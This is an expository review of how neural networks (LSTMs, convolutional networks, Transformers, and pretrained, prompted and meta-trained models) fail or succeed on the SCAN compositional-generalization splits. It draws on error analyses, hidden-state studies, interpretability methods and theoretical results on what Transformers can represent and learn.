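A network's test score shows how often it fails but not which rule it learned. Its wrong answers and internal states give some clues, but most of the detailed evidence comes from recurrent networks and may not apply to Transformers. Moisio and colleagues doubt that their own Transformer results would hold for every sequence-to-sequence network, because earlier work found large differences between Transformers and LSTMs. For example, an LSTM nearly always fails on "(verb) around right", while the best plain Transformer that Chaabouni and colleagues trained is close to perfect.

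### Inconsistent errors in recurrent and convolutional networks

The errors that Lake and Baroni's LSTM made on the length and add-jump splits reflect what the network learned, rather than a failure of greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks one action at a time, so it can miss an output that has a higher overall probability under the network. To check for this, Lake and Baroni compared the LSTM's probability for each wrong output with its probability for the correct one. On the length split, the wrong output was more probable for almost every error. Greedy decoding caused, on average, less than one error across the 3,920 test commands, and it did not explain the add-jump errors either.

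The errors don't follow any simple rule. Each row below pairs two commands that went to the same network:

| Network | Split | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Add "turn left" | jump right and turn left twice | jump right and turn left |
| LSTM | "(verb) around right" | jump right after walk around right | walk around right |
| Convolutional | Add-jump | jump left after walk | jump left after run |

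The first row comes from a run in which the LSTM made only 45 errors on 1,208 test commands. All 45 failed commands joined another phrase to "turn left" (22 errors) or "turn left thrice" (23 errors). Each of these phrases appears in just over 400 test commands, so the LSTM got each right about 95% of the time. A learner with one rule for "turn left" and another for "and" should also get the remaining 5% right.

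On add-jump, the same LSTM design translated only two of the longer commands correctly: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with "jump", like the one-word training command, but the LSTM failed on the other 100 commands that begin with "jump and".

In the second row, Loula and colleagues' LSTM got seven of the eight actions for "walk around right" correct but replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn. This mistake fits neither of the two rules that the training data allow, since treating "around left" as a single unit would not explain three right turns and one left. The correct output for the longer command begins with the eight correct actions for "walk around right", and the LSTM produced that output without error, so it did not translate the longer command by first translating the shorter one.

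In the third row, a convolutional network left out the jump in "jump left after run". *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* reports that the error rate was fairly stable across words. If such a network had failed to learn the rule for one word, its errors should have been concentrated in commands with that word.

### Where long outputs go wrong

Newman and colleagues print several complete outputs from LSTMs trained on the length split and evaluated in the oracle-length test. In the table, "×8" means the network wrote a pair of actions eight times.

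| Correct output | LSTM trained with EOS | LSTM trained without EOS |
|---|---|---|
| LTURN LOOK ×12 | LTURN LOOK ×8, then a mixture of LOOK and JUMP | Correct |
| LTURN JUMP ×8, LTURN RUN ×4 | LTURN JUMP ×9, LTURN RUN ×3 | Correct |
| RTURN JUMP ×12, LTURN RUN ×12 | RTURN JUMP ×9, LTURN RUN ×7, then RUN 16 times | RTURN JUMP ×8, LTURN RUN ×16 |

Newman and colleagues say that the LSTM trained with EOS tends to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones once its output is longer than any in training. The 16 repetitions of RUN fit this description. But in all three examples, the first wrong action comes between the 17th and the 19th, within the training limit of 22, so length alone can't explain these first errors.

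The missing phrases may be a better explanation, since the correct outputs in the first and last rows each begin with one of the eight phrases that never occur in training. In the last row, the LSTM trained without EOS starts with RTURN JUMP eight times, which is the correct translation of "jump around right twice". It then repeats the next phrase until the output reaches 48 actions, which is the endless repetition that the oracle-length scores suggested.

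Newman and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common each error is. A result from Lake and Baroni also complicates the explanation. When given the correct output length, their best recurrent network for this split, a gated recurrent unit with attention, got 22.8% of the 48-action outputs right. Repeating one phrase until the output reached that length would solve only the 16 of these 128 commands (12.5%) that use the same phrase twice, so the network must have switched phrases after exactly 24 actions on some of the others.

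### Hidden states in LSTMs

A recurrent network's hidden state is the list of numbers that carries its running summary forward. Lake and Baroni compared the LSTM's hidden states after it had read different commands. They used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For an LSTM trained on add-jump, the closest training commands were:

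| Command | Closest training command | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| run | look | 0.73 |
| jump | run | 0.15 |
| run twice | look twice | 0.72 |
| jump twice | walk and walk | 0.19 |

The LSTM represents "run" much like the other verbs, but "jump" has no close neighbors. Its second-nearest is "walk", with a similarity of 0.13, barely above "turn right" at 0.12. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network does not apply "twice" and other modifiers to "jump" because it has not connected "jump" to the other verbs. In a network trained on the random split, where "jump" appears in many commands, the neighbors of "jump" resemble those of "run".

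These similarities alone don't prove that the isolation of "jump" causes the errors. Better evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, who froze a Transformer's encoder and decoder after training them on other verbs and found that fitting "jump" into these layers was enough for the model to pass the test.

Newman and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot LSTM hidden states, each made up of 200 numbers, in two dimensions. The method finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation. These two directions are the axes of the plot.

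In the plot for the LSTM trained with EOS, the hidden states form a cluster where EOS is the most probable next token. Once the hidden state enters this cluster, it stays there, even if the researchers block EOS to make the network continue. Newman and colleagues call the cluster a length attractor. The LSTM trained without EOS has no such cluster, and its hidden state keeps moving between regions associated with different actions.

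For one command with 48 actions, the states did not reach the attractor until position 33. Newman and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM has some ability to produce longer outputs, which the attractor suppresses. In the last row of the table of outputs, which is for a different command, the endless repetition of RUN also begins with the 33rd action.

The SCAN plots capture only 29.83% of the variation in states for the LSTM trained with EOS and 27.78% for the one trained without it. Points that are far apart in such a plot are also far apart in the full space, but points that look close may differ in directions the plot leaves out. The repeated actions support the claim that states get stuck, but the plots alone don't rule out a good deal of movement.

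Newman and colleagues found a different pattern when LSTMs had to close brackets in the correct order. Two components captured 67.52% of the variation with EOS and 62.27% without. The LSTM trained with EOS sorted its states by position, which stretched each cluster into a band. On sequences ten times longer than those in training, later states gathered at the ends of the bands or left them, and the LSTM became worse at choosing the right bracket. On SCAN, the LSTMs track position whether or not they train with EOS, because the task requires a network to keep count of its actions. Sorting by position therefore can't by itself explain why one LSTM does better than the other.

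Removing EOS from training changed both the hidden states and the accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the attractor causes the errors than a plot of one network, but it doesn't prove it, because removing EOS could affect accuracy in some other way. Newman and colleagues did not analyze the hidden states of their Transformers, so their evidence for the attractor is limited to LSTMs.

### Predicting a Transformer's errors from its word vectors

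*Adversarial Concept Search*, published in June 2026, tests whether the angles between a Transformer's internal vectors predict which SCAN commands it will get wrong. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. If a command combines features with similar directions, the network may confuse them.

The researchers trained decoder-only Transformers with ten layers and vectors of 8, 12, 32 or 64 numbers. Each network saw 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% or 80% of the distinct training commands, repeated to make 100,000 examples. For each word, the researchers averaged the network's internal vectors at that word across the training commands that contain it. They then calculated an interference score for every test command:

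1. List each different word in the command once.
2. For each word, add up the absolute cosines between its vector and those of the other words.
3. Take the largest of these sums and divide it by the number of words.

Suppose a command has three words whose pairwise cosines are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The largest sum is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the interference score is 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27.

Accuracy ranged from 16.9% for the narrowest network trained on 4% of the commands to 99.9% for the widest trained on 80%. To test the predictions, the researchers ranked the commands from highest to lowest interference and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is close to 100% if all the failures come first, and a random order gives roughly the failure rate. Five of their 11 results are:

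| Vector size | Share of commands in training | Failure rate (%) | Score of the ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 29.7 | 45.9 |
| 64 | 4% | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| 8 | 8% | 53.2 | 57.2 |
| 8 | 16% | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| 64 | 16% | 1.5 | 7.6 |

The ranking beat chance in all 11 cases, but often only slightly. The strongest correlation between interference and correctness was −0.28, so interference accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in correctness.

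The pattern generally held among commands with the same number of words, so command length does not explain the result. The pattern was weaker for two-word commands, where the Transformers often confused one modifier with another, for example by translating "jump twice" as three jumps. In 11 of 13 cases, interference also correlated more strongly with errors than word frequency or co-occurrence did.

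Another test compared 75 Transformers trained on the same commands from different random starting points. If each network's errors came from its own geometry, its own ranking should predict them better than the other 74 networks' rankings do. Ordered from worst to best predictor, a network's own ranking came 42nd of 75 on average, where chance is 38th. The difference is statistically significant, but the other networks' rankings predicted the errors nearly as well. Most of what the score predicts therefore seems to come from something the networks share, such as their training data.

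The study varies the number of commands shown to the networks but does not test the length or template splits. The interference score would also miss some of the difficulty of those splits because it ignores word order. "Jump around left thrice and walk" gets the same score as "walk and jump around left thrice", although only the first requires the network to stop repeating and produce a different action.

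These results can be reconciled with the nearest-neighbor evidence, in which "jump" was too far from "run", because a network needs to process the two verbs alike when it applies "twice" but distinguish them when both appear in one command. Vectors can support both if they represent a word's role separately from its meaning, as in Jiang and Bansal's Transformer, which has two vectors per word.

### Testing whether an internal state causes errors

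Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a network's internal states. Vegner and colleagues warn that the network may not use that property. They cite a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a Transformer's states contained the hidden variables needed to solve a task. The Transformer used them on familiar kinds of problems but not on new combinations, which it failed to solve.

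To test for a cause, researchers have to change the internal states and see whether the output changes. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, attempted this with small decoder-only Transformers and a simplified version of SCAN. They measured how well a simple learned function could predict the internal state for a phrase like "jump twice" from the states of its parts. They trained the Transformers on short commands and tested them on commands with five to 12 verbs.

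An and Du inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As they added more words, the prediction error rose about sixfold and test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve relating prediction error to accuracy explained 73% of the variation in average accuracy across these conditions. The extra words could have affected both, so this relationship doesn't show that one caused the other.

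An and Du then trained Transformers with a penalty on the prediction error. The error fell and accuracy rose (p = 0.023), which is evidence that the penalty helps. But they define the state for "jump twice" as the average of the states for "jump" and "twice", and the function used in the penalty receives both of those states. The function could therefore learn to average them regardless of what the Transformer had learned about "twice". The penalty might improve accuracy for another reason, and they compare it only with ordinary training.

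Activation patching is more precise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an internal state from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes. With a Transformer trained on the length split, they could copy the state for "thrice" from "jump opposite left thrice", which occurs in training, into "jump around left thrice", which does not. If the network then produced the repetition it had left out, its state for "thrice" would be a likely cause of the error.

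Researchers have also intervened on Transformers trained for related tasks. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) identified a group of components that a small Transformer uses to infer how to combine symbols. They confirmed the group's role by disabling components, then steered the output by editing internal states. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) combines a search for smaller networks within a trained Transformer with causal tests, on English-to-Japanese translation and semantic parsing.

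*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) traces a Transformer's failure on longer inputs to the way some of its attention heads weight tokens. The Transformer scored 61.9% on a task that required following a series of moves around a circle, where guessing would score 20%. Some of its heads gave equal weight to every token. Because attention weights sum to one, such a head measures the proportion of tokens of a given type instead of their number. Three left moves out of ten and 30 out of 100 both give 0.3. Replacing a different move with a left move changes the proportion by 0.1 in the ten-move sequence but only 0.01 in the 100-move sequence, so exact counts become harder to recover as the input grows.

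## What theory says Transformers can represent and learn

A Transformer might fail the length split because no setting of its weights translates all of SCAN correctly, or because such weights exist but training doesn't find them. In the first case researchers would need a different network, and in the second they would need different data or a different way of training.

### A Transformer built to solve SCAN

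Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) showed that such weights exist by constructing them with *ALTA*, a programming language whose compiler turns programs into Transformer weights. A program stores variables at each token, uses attention heads to copy them between tokens, and updates them with if-then rules. The compiler turns the rules into the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately. All layers have the same weights.

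The SCAN program first parses the command with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. A "shift" puts the next word on the stack. A "reduce" replaces the top items with a single symbol when they match a grammar rule, and records that rule in a parse tree. For "jump twice", the steps are:

| Step | Stack afterwards | Rule recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | jump | – |
| Reduce | phrase | phrase → jump |
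| Shift | phrase, twice | – |
| Reduce | phrase | phrase → phrase twice |

The program then walks through the tree and writes the actions. Extra "memory" tokens beside the command hold the stack, the tree and the output.

The compiled network has 13 attention heads and fewer than 2,000 feed-forward dimensions, and it translates every SCAN command correctly. The program's variables can take more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but the network stays small because each rule checks only a few variables.

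The network is very deep, however, because each layer carries out one step. During parsing, the attention heads fetch the next word and the top three symbols on the stack, and the rules determine whether to shift or reduce. Longer commands need more parsing steps, and longer outputs need more steps through the tree. The longest SCAN examples take up to 512 layers. A nine-word command needs only nine shifts and a similar number of reductions, so the network must use most of those layers to write the actions.

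A network with a fixed number of layers would be too shallow to run this program on sufficiently long commands. But SCAN's commands have at most nine words and its outputs at most 48 actions, so a fixed number of layers is enough. That number could be much lower than 512, and Shaw and colleagues think more efficient programs probably exist. A SCAN command has at most four levels of structure (a direction, "around" or "opposite", a repetition and a connective), and a network could process all the phrases at one level simultaneously.

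An ordinary decoder also needs less depth than the compiled network, because it runs through its layers again for every action, while the compiled network has no decoder and produces the whole output in one pass. Jiang and Bansal's Transformer with counters solved the length split with only two encoder layers and two decoder layers, so lack of depth can't explain why small Transformers fail on SCAN.

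### What training finds instead

Shaw and colleagues also trained ordinary encoder-decoder Transformers on the length split, with up to 256 layers in the encoder and 256 in the decoder to match the program's 512 layers. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs.

| Layers in each half | 2 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, relative encoding | 11 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
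| Shared weights, absolute encoding | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Separate weights, relative encoding | 9 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Separate weights, absolute encoding | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | – | – |

All these networks, even those with two layers, fit the training set. None reached the 20% that Csordás and colleagues obtained with relative encoding, so better settings exist. But the deeper networks still did not learn the program's solution.

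Shaw and colleagues suspect that training favors solutions that need few layers. Their main evidence comes from parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They compared two programs:

- One moves along the sequence, one token per layer, and flips a bit at every one. It needs seven rules.
- The other counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether that count is odd. It needs 31 rules for the training set, which had at most 20 ones per sequence.

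Ordinary Transformers with relative encoding handled some longer sequences, but only those with no more than about 20 ones. The second program behaves the same way when it has rules only for the counts in training. The networks thus acted like this program, which has fewer layers but more rules. This evidence comes from the networks' outputs, not their weights.

In another experiment, Shaw and colleagues deleted every rule from their program that no training command uses. The reduced program still scored 100% on the length split and on the high-divergence splits. "Jump around left thrice" never occurs in training for the length split, but the training commands use every rule needed to translate it. If the training set included the program's intermediate steps, a learner would therefore have an example of each rule. It includes only commands and actions, so the learner has to work out the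 steps, and several procedures fit the data.

The same paper includes two theorems about learning from intermediate steps. If the training set never requires some part of a rule, training leaves some of the compiled weights undetermined. If it requires every part, the compiled weights are a local optimum, meaning a small change to any one weight increases the training loss, but training might still reach different weights. The theorems assume that the network learns to reproduce the program's internal states, and ordinary SCAN training does not provide those states.

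On the parity task, training on the internal states of the seven-rule program gave 100% accuracy on longer sequences, compared with at most 65% for ordinary training. Jiang and Bansal's counters similarly supplied part of the intermediate state for SCAN.

### Which fragments a learner can exchange

Without intermediate steps, a learner might compare training examples and exchange parts that seem to do the same thing. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define how far this strategy can go. Two fragments are interchangeable if they meet both of these conditions:

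1. The training set contains at least *k* pairs of inputs that differ only in having one fragment in place of the other.
2. The two inputs in every such pair have the same output.

The coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs that a learner can reach from a training example through such exchanges. In SCAN, "turn opposite left" and "turn left twice" both translate to LTURN LTURN, so a learner could replace one with the other to get from "walk and turn opposite left" to "walk and turn left twice".

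The table shows the exchanges that might produce "walk around right" in the split that holds out "(verb) around right". Each complete action sequence counts as one output.

| Exchange | Training evidence | Interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| "left" for "right" | "walk opposite left" and "walk opposite right" have different outputs | No |
| "opposite" for "around" | "walk opposite left" and "walk around left" have different outputs | No |
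| "look" for "walk" | "look around left" and "walk around left" have different outputs | No |
| "around left" for "around right" | No training command contains "around right" | No |

The other ways of dividing the three words fail too, so the command is outside the coverage for any value of *k*. The definition applies only to fragments with identical effects, so it does not cover the symmetry between "left" and "right". Chang and colleagues attribute generalization outside the coverage to other mechanisms, including one they call "property-based", which seems to fit this case.

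In experiments, an eight-layer Transformer stayed at chance, about 2%, on examples outside the coverage. On examples inside it, accuracy rose with the number of training contexts that showed two fragments to be interchangeable. The tasks used random functions so that the network had no other regularity to exploit.

SCAN has many other regularities, so coverage doesn't predict its scores. "Jump around right" is also outside the coverage of its own split, because "jump" and "walk" never have the same output, yet Transformers solve that split. The best plain Transformer also scored 97.6% on "(verb) around right". The formal definition assumes fixed-length inputs and a one-token output, but SCAN has neither.

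*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a related standard, under which a test combination counts as new only if its overall effect differs from that of every training combination. Its evidence comes mainly from tasks that apply operations in sequence, and the paper does not settle whether the result extends to hierarchical structures like SCAN's.

### Conditions that guarantee generalization

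*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* proves a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteed compositional generalization. The network must follow the same steps as some correct procedure for the task, and training must include every input that each step will receive at test time. The network's intermediate values must also correspond one-to-one with those of the procedure. Otherwise, the network could use one value for two different values in the procedure and lose information it needs, or use two values for the same one, in which case a later step might receive a version that was absent from training.

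Exclusive or (XOR) returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. In a small example, networks trained on six of the eight possible inputs had to compute (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃. One network calculated the first XOR separately, while noise and a penalty on large values compressed the result. It got both held-out inputs right in all 25 runs. A network that processed all three bits together got both wrong in every run, as did versions that violated any one of the three requirements (matching steps, no lost information and no redundant values).

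The proof that the condition is sufficient goes step by step. If a step receives an input it handled correctly in training, in the same form, it passes the correct result to the next step. The proof that it is necessary adds the assumption that nobody can guarantee success unless training covers the inputs to every step. A network that violates the condition may still generalize, but without a guarantee.

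The paper applies its condition to add-jump, using the recurrent design with two vectors per word that Jiang and Bansal later adapted. Compression gives all four verbs the same role vector, because this is the most compact code that still fits the training data. The network can then process "jump twice" the same way as "walk twice". Part of the proof is a computer search that found no code as compact that gave the verbs different roles.

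The simplest code sorts the words into just four classes. These classes do not follow the grammar, since "jump" is in the same class as "left" and "around", but they are enough because their order still distinguishes one command structure from another.

The proof assumes that compression reaches its minimum, that each attention step focuses on one word, and that a command's structure determines its output length. A standard Transformer combines a word's role and meaning in one vector and has no comparable pressure to compress the role. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to it, which is consistent with its near-zero scores on add-jump.

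Whether the length split can meet the condition depends on how we divide the task into steps. If one step applies "thrice" to the eight actions of "jump around left", that step never occurs in the training set. If the steps are as small as the rules in the ALTA program, the training commands use every rule the test commands need.

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, start from a negative result. If a learner can choose any function at all, it can always choose one that is correct up to the training length and wrong afterwards. A guarantee must therefore restrict the functions a network can learn. One of their results uses a simplified Transformer with a single attention layer:

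yᵢ = ω(Σ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + xᵢ), summed over all *j* ≤ *i*

Here xᵢ is the token at position *i*, ψ processes a pair of tokens, and ω turns the total into an output. Suppose the true rule has this form, the training data cover every combination of values for every pair of positions, and some technical conditions hold. A learner that reaches the lowest possible loss will also be correct on longer sequences and new combinations. This holds because the rule depends only on pairs of tokens and is the same at every length.

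These assumptions don't hold for Transformers trained on SCAN. The proof requires tokens with continuous values, but SCAN's words are discrete. The simplified network also leaves out softmax and produces one output per input token, whereas SCAN requires an output of a different length from the input.

The splits differ in whether they meet the requirement to cover all pairs. The training sets of the add-jump and "(verb) around right" splits leave out word pairs that the test requires, while the length split's training set includes every pair in "jump around left thrice" and leaves out only the full combination. A Transformer with several layers can learn rules that depend on more than two words, so covering the pairs does not guarantee that it will handle the full phrase correctly.

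### Short programs and longer sequences

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a way to predict which tasks Transformers will extend to longer sequences. They use RASP-L, a simple programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one Transformer layer. It has operations that act on each token separately and others that imitate attention, but no loops. They conjecture that a decoder-only Transformer is likely to handle longer sequences if three conditions hold:

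1. One Transformer can represent the correct next-token rule for every length.
2. A RASP-L program can express the rule.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

The conjecture rests on a simple model of learning, in which training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues offer the conjecture as a way to predict results and do not claim that trained weights resemble the weights that would implement the program.

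Their first example is counting. Given the numbers 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this by adding one to the last number and stopping when it reaches the second number in the prompt. A Transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100. The stopping point is in the prompt. The researchers also packed several examples into each training sequence, so absolute position was not a reliable sign that an example had ended, whereas it is in SCAN's length split.

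It is hard to say what the conjecture predicts for SCAN. SCAN is finite, so there is no rule for sequences of unlimited length. To choose the next action, a program would also have to work out how far it had got through a repetition, and RASP-L allows only simple operations on positions, such as comparing them or moving by one. The ALTA program doesn't settle this, because it relies on a loop. The third condition restates the problem of underdetermination more precisely, but applying it would require writing the competing SCAN programs and comparing their lengths.

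*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that need a loop. Its models run the same layers more times for harder inputs, and they outperformed the baselines on tasks such as parity and addition. The ALTA program runs in a similar way, but the SCAN networks that Shaw and colleagues trained used the same number of layers for every command.

Later work turned the conjecture into theorems. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a length generalization guarantee for tasks that can be expressed in C-RASP, a related language whose programs gather information by counting earlier tokens that have some property. The guarantee assumes an idealized learner that picks the least complex Transformer that fits all inputs up to a given length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*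 (2026) explains that the result concerns a series of Transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that eventually converge to one algorithm.

Unlike the ideal learner in the theory, ordinary training on SCAN does not search for the least complex network, and the length split has a single training limit of 22 actions. Even for an ideal learner, we might not be able to tell from the theory whether that limit is high enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no general method can calculate the training length that C-RASP tasks require.

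### Tests of the predictions

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a task is easy to learn just because a short program can solve it. A small network might find that program by chance, but a large network with random starting weights would probably mix many computations together.

*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025) tested the conjecture on 137 automatically generated tasks. A search procedure kept the shortest program for each task. Transformers were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on and scored close to zero on longer sequences.

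Some of these failures occurred because the network ended its output at the wrong point. In one task, the network had to find the most common symbol in a sequence and write it once for every input token. Accuracy on sequences of 41 to 50 tokens was 0%, but rose to 93% when Cheng supplied the correct output length. On most of the other tasks, accuracy stayed near zero even with the correct length.

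Cheng concludes that the results contradict the conjecture, but the test does not quite match it. The conjecture requires a short program for predicting the next token, while Cheng generated programs that convert a complete input into a complete output. A short program for the full conversion does not guarantee a short one for next-token prediction. Cheng acknowledges that the automatic method could not produce next-token programs. The results do show that a short description of a task is not enough by itself.

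In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks, which did not include SCAN. To test length generalization, they trained Transformers on problems of sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three network sizes and nine position encodings, with five runs each, and counted a task as solved if at least one trained network scored above 90% at every size.

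C-RASP did best, with 13 correct predictions out of 16. This is only three more than a theory that always predicted failure would have scored, because ten of the tasks turned out to be hard. Across the theories, predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. Altabaa and colleagues explain that a prediction of success often rests on a handmade solution, which training may never find. The ALTA program for SCAN is one such solution.

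The tasks most like SCAN involve nested brackets, which, like SCAN, require a network to track structure within structure. When brackets could be nested at most four deep, every theory that applied to the task predicted success. Transformers of every size learned these tasks when the training and test problems were equally long, but none of the 27 combinations of network size and position encoding generalized to the longest problems. With one type of bracket and no limit on depth, only one run succeeded, and it used no position encoding. On a retrieval task, relative encodings worked instead, and none of the theories explains such differences between encodings.

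The bracket results resemble the gap between SCAN's random and length splits, but the bracket problems grew to eight times the largest training size, while SCAN's longest outputs are only a little over twice the training limit. Most of SCAN's test commands also contain a phrase that never occurs in training, so a Transformer that could extend a familiar pattern to any length might still fail them.

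## Pretrained, prompted and meta-trained systems on the same splits

Some systems that contain Transformers score above 99% on SCAN's hard splits. Each has an advantage over a Transformer trained only on SCAN, such as knowledge of English or a list of the grammar's rules. Comparing these advantages with the splits each system solves helps identify what the ordinary Transformer lacks.

### Pretraining on English

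T5 models are Transformers pretrained on English text by filling in missing words. In 2020, Furrer and colleagues trained five sizes of pretrained T5 on each SCAN split. The table compares three of them with a T5-small trained from random weights.

| Split | T5-small from scratch | T5-small, pretrained | T5-base, pretrained | T5-11B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-jump | 1.4 | 84.1 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
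| "(verb) right" | 44.6 | 88.7 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| "(verb) opposite right" | 30.5 | 58.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| "(verb) around right" | 5.3 | 31.8 | 33.2 | 49.2 |
| Length | 19.4 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| Maximum compound divergence | 0.9 | 6.9 | 15.4 | 9.1 |

Pretraining helped most on add-jump. Furrer and colleagues suggest that it gives similar words similar internal vectors, so the network can treat "jump" like "walk". This fits the data augmentation results, where a Transformer learned to use "jump" after training on many other verbs. It also explains why pretraining helped less on some splits that require a new phrase. Even with 11 billion parameters, T5 translated only about half of the "(verb) around right" commands.

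On the length split, pretraining lowered T5-small's score from 19.4% to 10.9%, and the largest model scored 2.0%. Furrer and colleagues leave open whether pretraining harms a network's ability to build longer structures. They compared only T5-small with a version without pretraining, and they ran the models larger than T5-base once on this split, so the larger models' low scores may have another cause. But no pretrained T5 scored above 19.8%, the share of test commands without a missing "thrice" phrase, so the length split seems to require something other than familiarity with English words.

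### Prompting with smaller problems

A large language model can attempt SCAN without any further training if its prompt contains a few worked examples. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models to divide each command into easier ones first. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice":

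1. The model receives eight examples of how to divide commands. It then lists four smaller problems: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. A new prompt contains 14 worked translations, followed by "look right". The model translates it.
3. The answer joins the prompt, and the model translates "look around right". This continues until it has translated the whole command.

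With this method, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% on the length split. It scored 16.7% with plain examples and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 translations but did not divide the commands first. Two other OpenAI models improved from 6% or less to 76.0% and 60.7%.

The models also had an easier output format because they wrote repetitions in Python notation. The answer for "look around right thrice" is a pair of actions multiplied by four and then by three, which a script expanded into 24 actions. The models therefore didn't need to write long outputs, although Zhou, Schärli and colleagues found that code-davinci-002 could expand such expressions with 99.7% accuracy after a few examples. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same notation, so the notation alone can't explain the improvement.

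The prompt also included a kind of phrase that the length split leaves out of training: one of the eight examples shows how to divide "look around right thrice and walk", but not which actions it requires. The 14 translations were meant to cover the meaning of every SCAN construction. The model wasn't trained on any particular split, so the splits differed only in which commands it had to translate. Its accuracy was the same on all of them.

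The model code-davinci-002 got only 13 commands in the length split's test set wrong. In seven, it treated "after" as "and". In the other six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around". For "run around right thrice", for example, it correctly found that "run around right" repeats a pair of actions four times, but wrote nine repetitions instead of 12.

These scores are from 2022 and are weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable. A newer model's high score on SCAN could come from memorized answers, because the commands and their answers have been public since 2018 and may be in its training data. The model code-davinci-002 may also have memorized answers, but that would not easily explain why it needed commands broken into smaller problems to score well.

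### Practice on many small languages

Meta-training gives a network practice at learning new languages from a few examples. Lake and Baroni (2023) call their version meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They generated 100,000 training episodes, each with its own small grammar. In each language, four words stand for colors, and three others repeat or rearrange those colors.

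In one such language, "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "dax fep" means RED RED RED. A learner should then translate "wif fep" as GREEN GREEN GREEN. The network receives 14 examples like these along with each new phrase. Because the meanings change from one episode to the next, the network has to infer them from the examples. After meta-training, its weights stay fixed, even for a new language.

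The network was a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. In the best run, it correctly translated every test phrase in a language held out of meta-training. Human participants were correct 80.7% of the time on the same task. When Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of Transformer on just the 14 examples, it got every test phrase wrong in all ten runs.

For SCAN, the training episodes used examples from each split's own training set instead of new grammars. In 95% of the episodes, the meanings of "walk", "look", "run", "jump", "left" and "right" were shuffled. One shuffle might turn "walk around left" into "walk around right" and give it the output RUN JUMP, repeated four times. Words such as "around" and "thrice" kept their meanings. At test time, the network received ten unshuffled training examples with each command. The table gives the average percentage of correct outputs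 over five runs.

| Split | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| Add-jump | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| "(verb) around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| "(verb) opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| Length | – | 0 |

Shuffling removes the ambiguity over whether "around left" is a single unit, because both the word after "around" and that word's meaning change between episodes. The network can succeed only if it learns what "around" does to any word that follows it. Shuffling also puts "jump" in every position that the other verbs occupy.

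But swapping one word for another does not make any output longer or supply the "thrice" phrases missing from the length split. The network also used absolute position encoding, which alone can reduce the score on this split to zero. Lake and Baroni distinguish productivity, the ability to produce longer or more complex structures, from systematicity, and leave productivity to future work.

### How far the practice carries over

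Lake and Baroni presented MLC as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), argue that it doesn't explain why minds that can think one thought can always think its variants, which was the original question. In their view, a network that behaves systematically after special training does not explain this. They also found that the network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and made unsystematic errors within it. Woydt and colleagues, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), had already disputed Lake and Baroni's claim.

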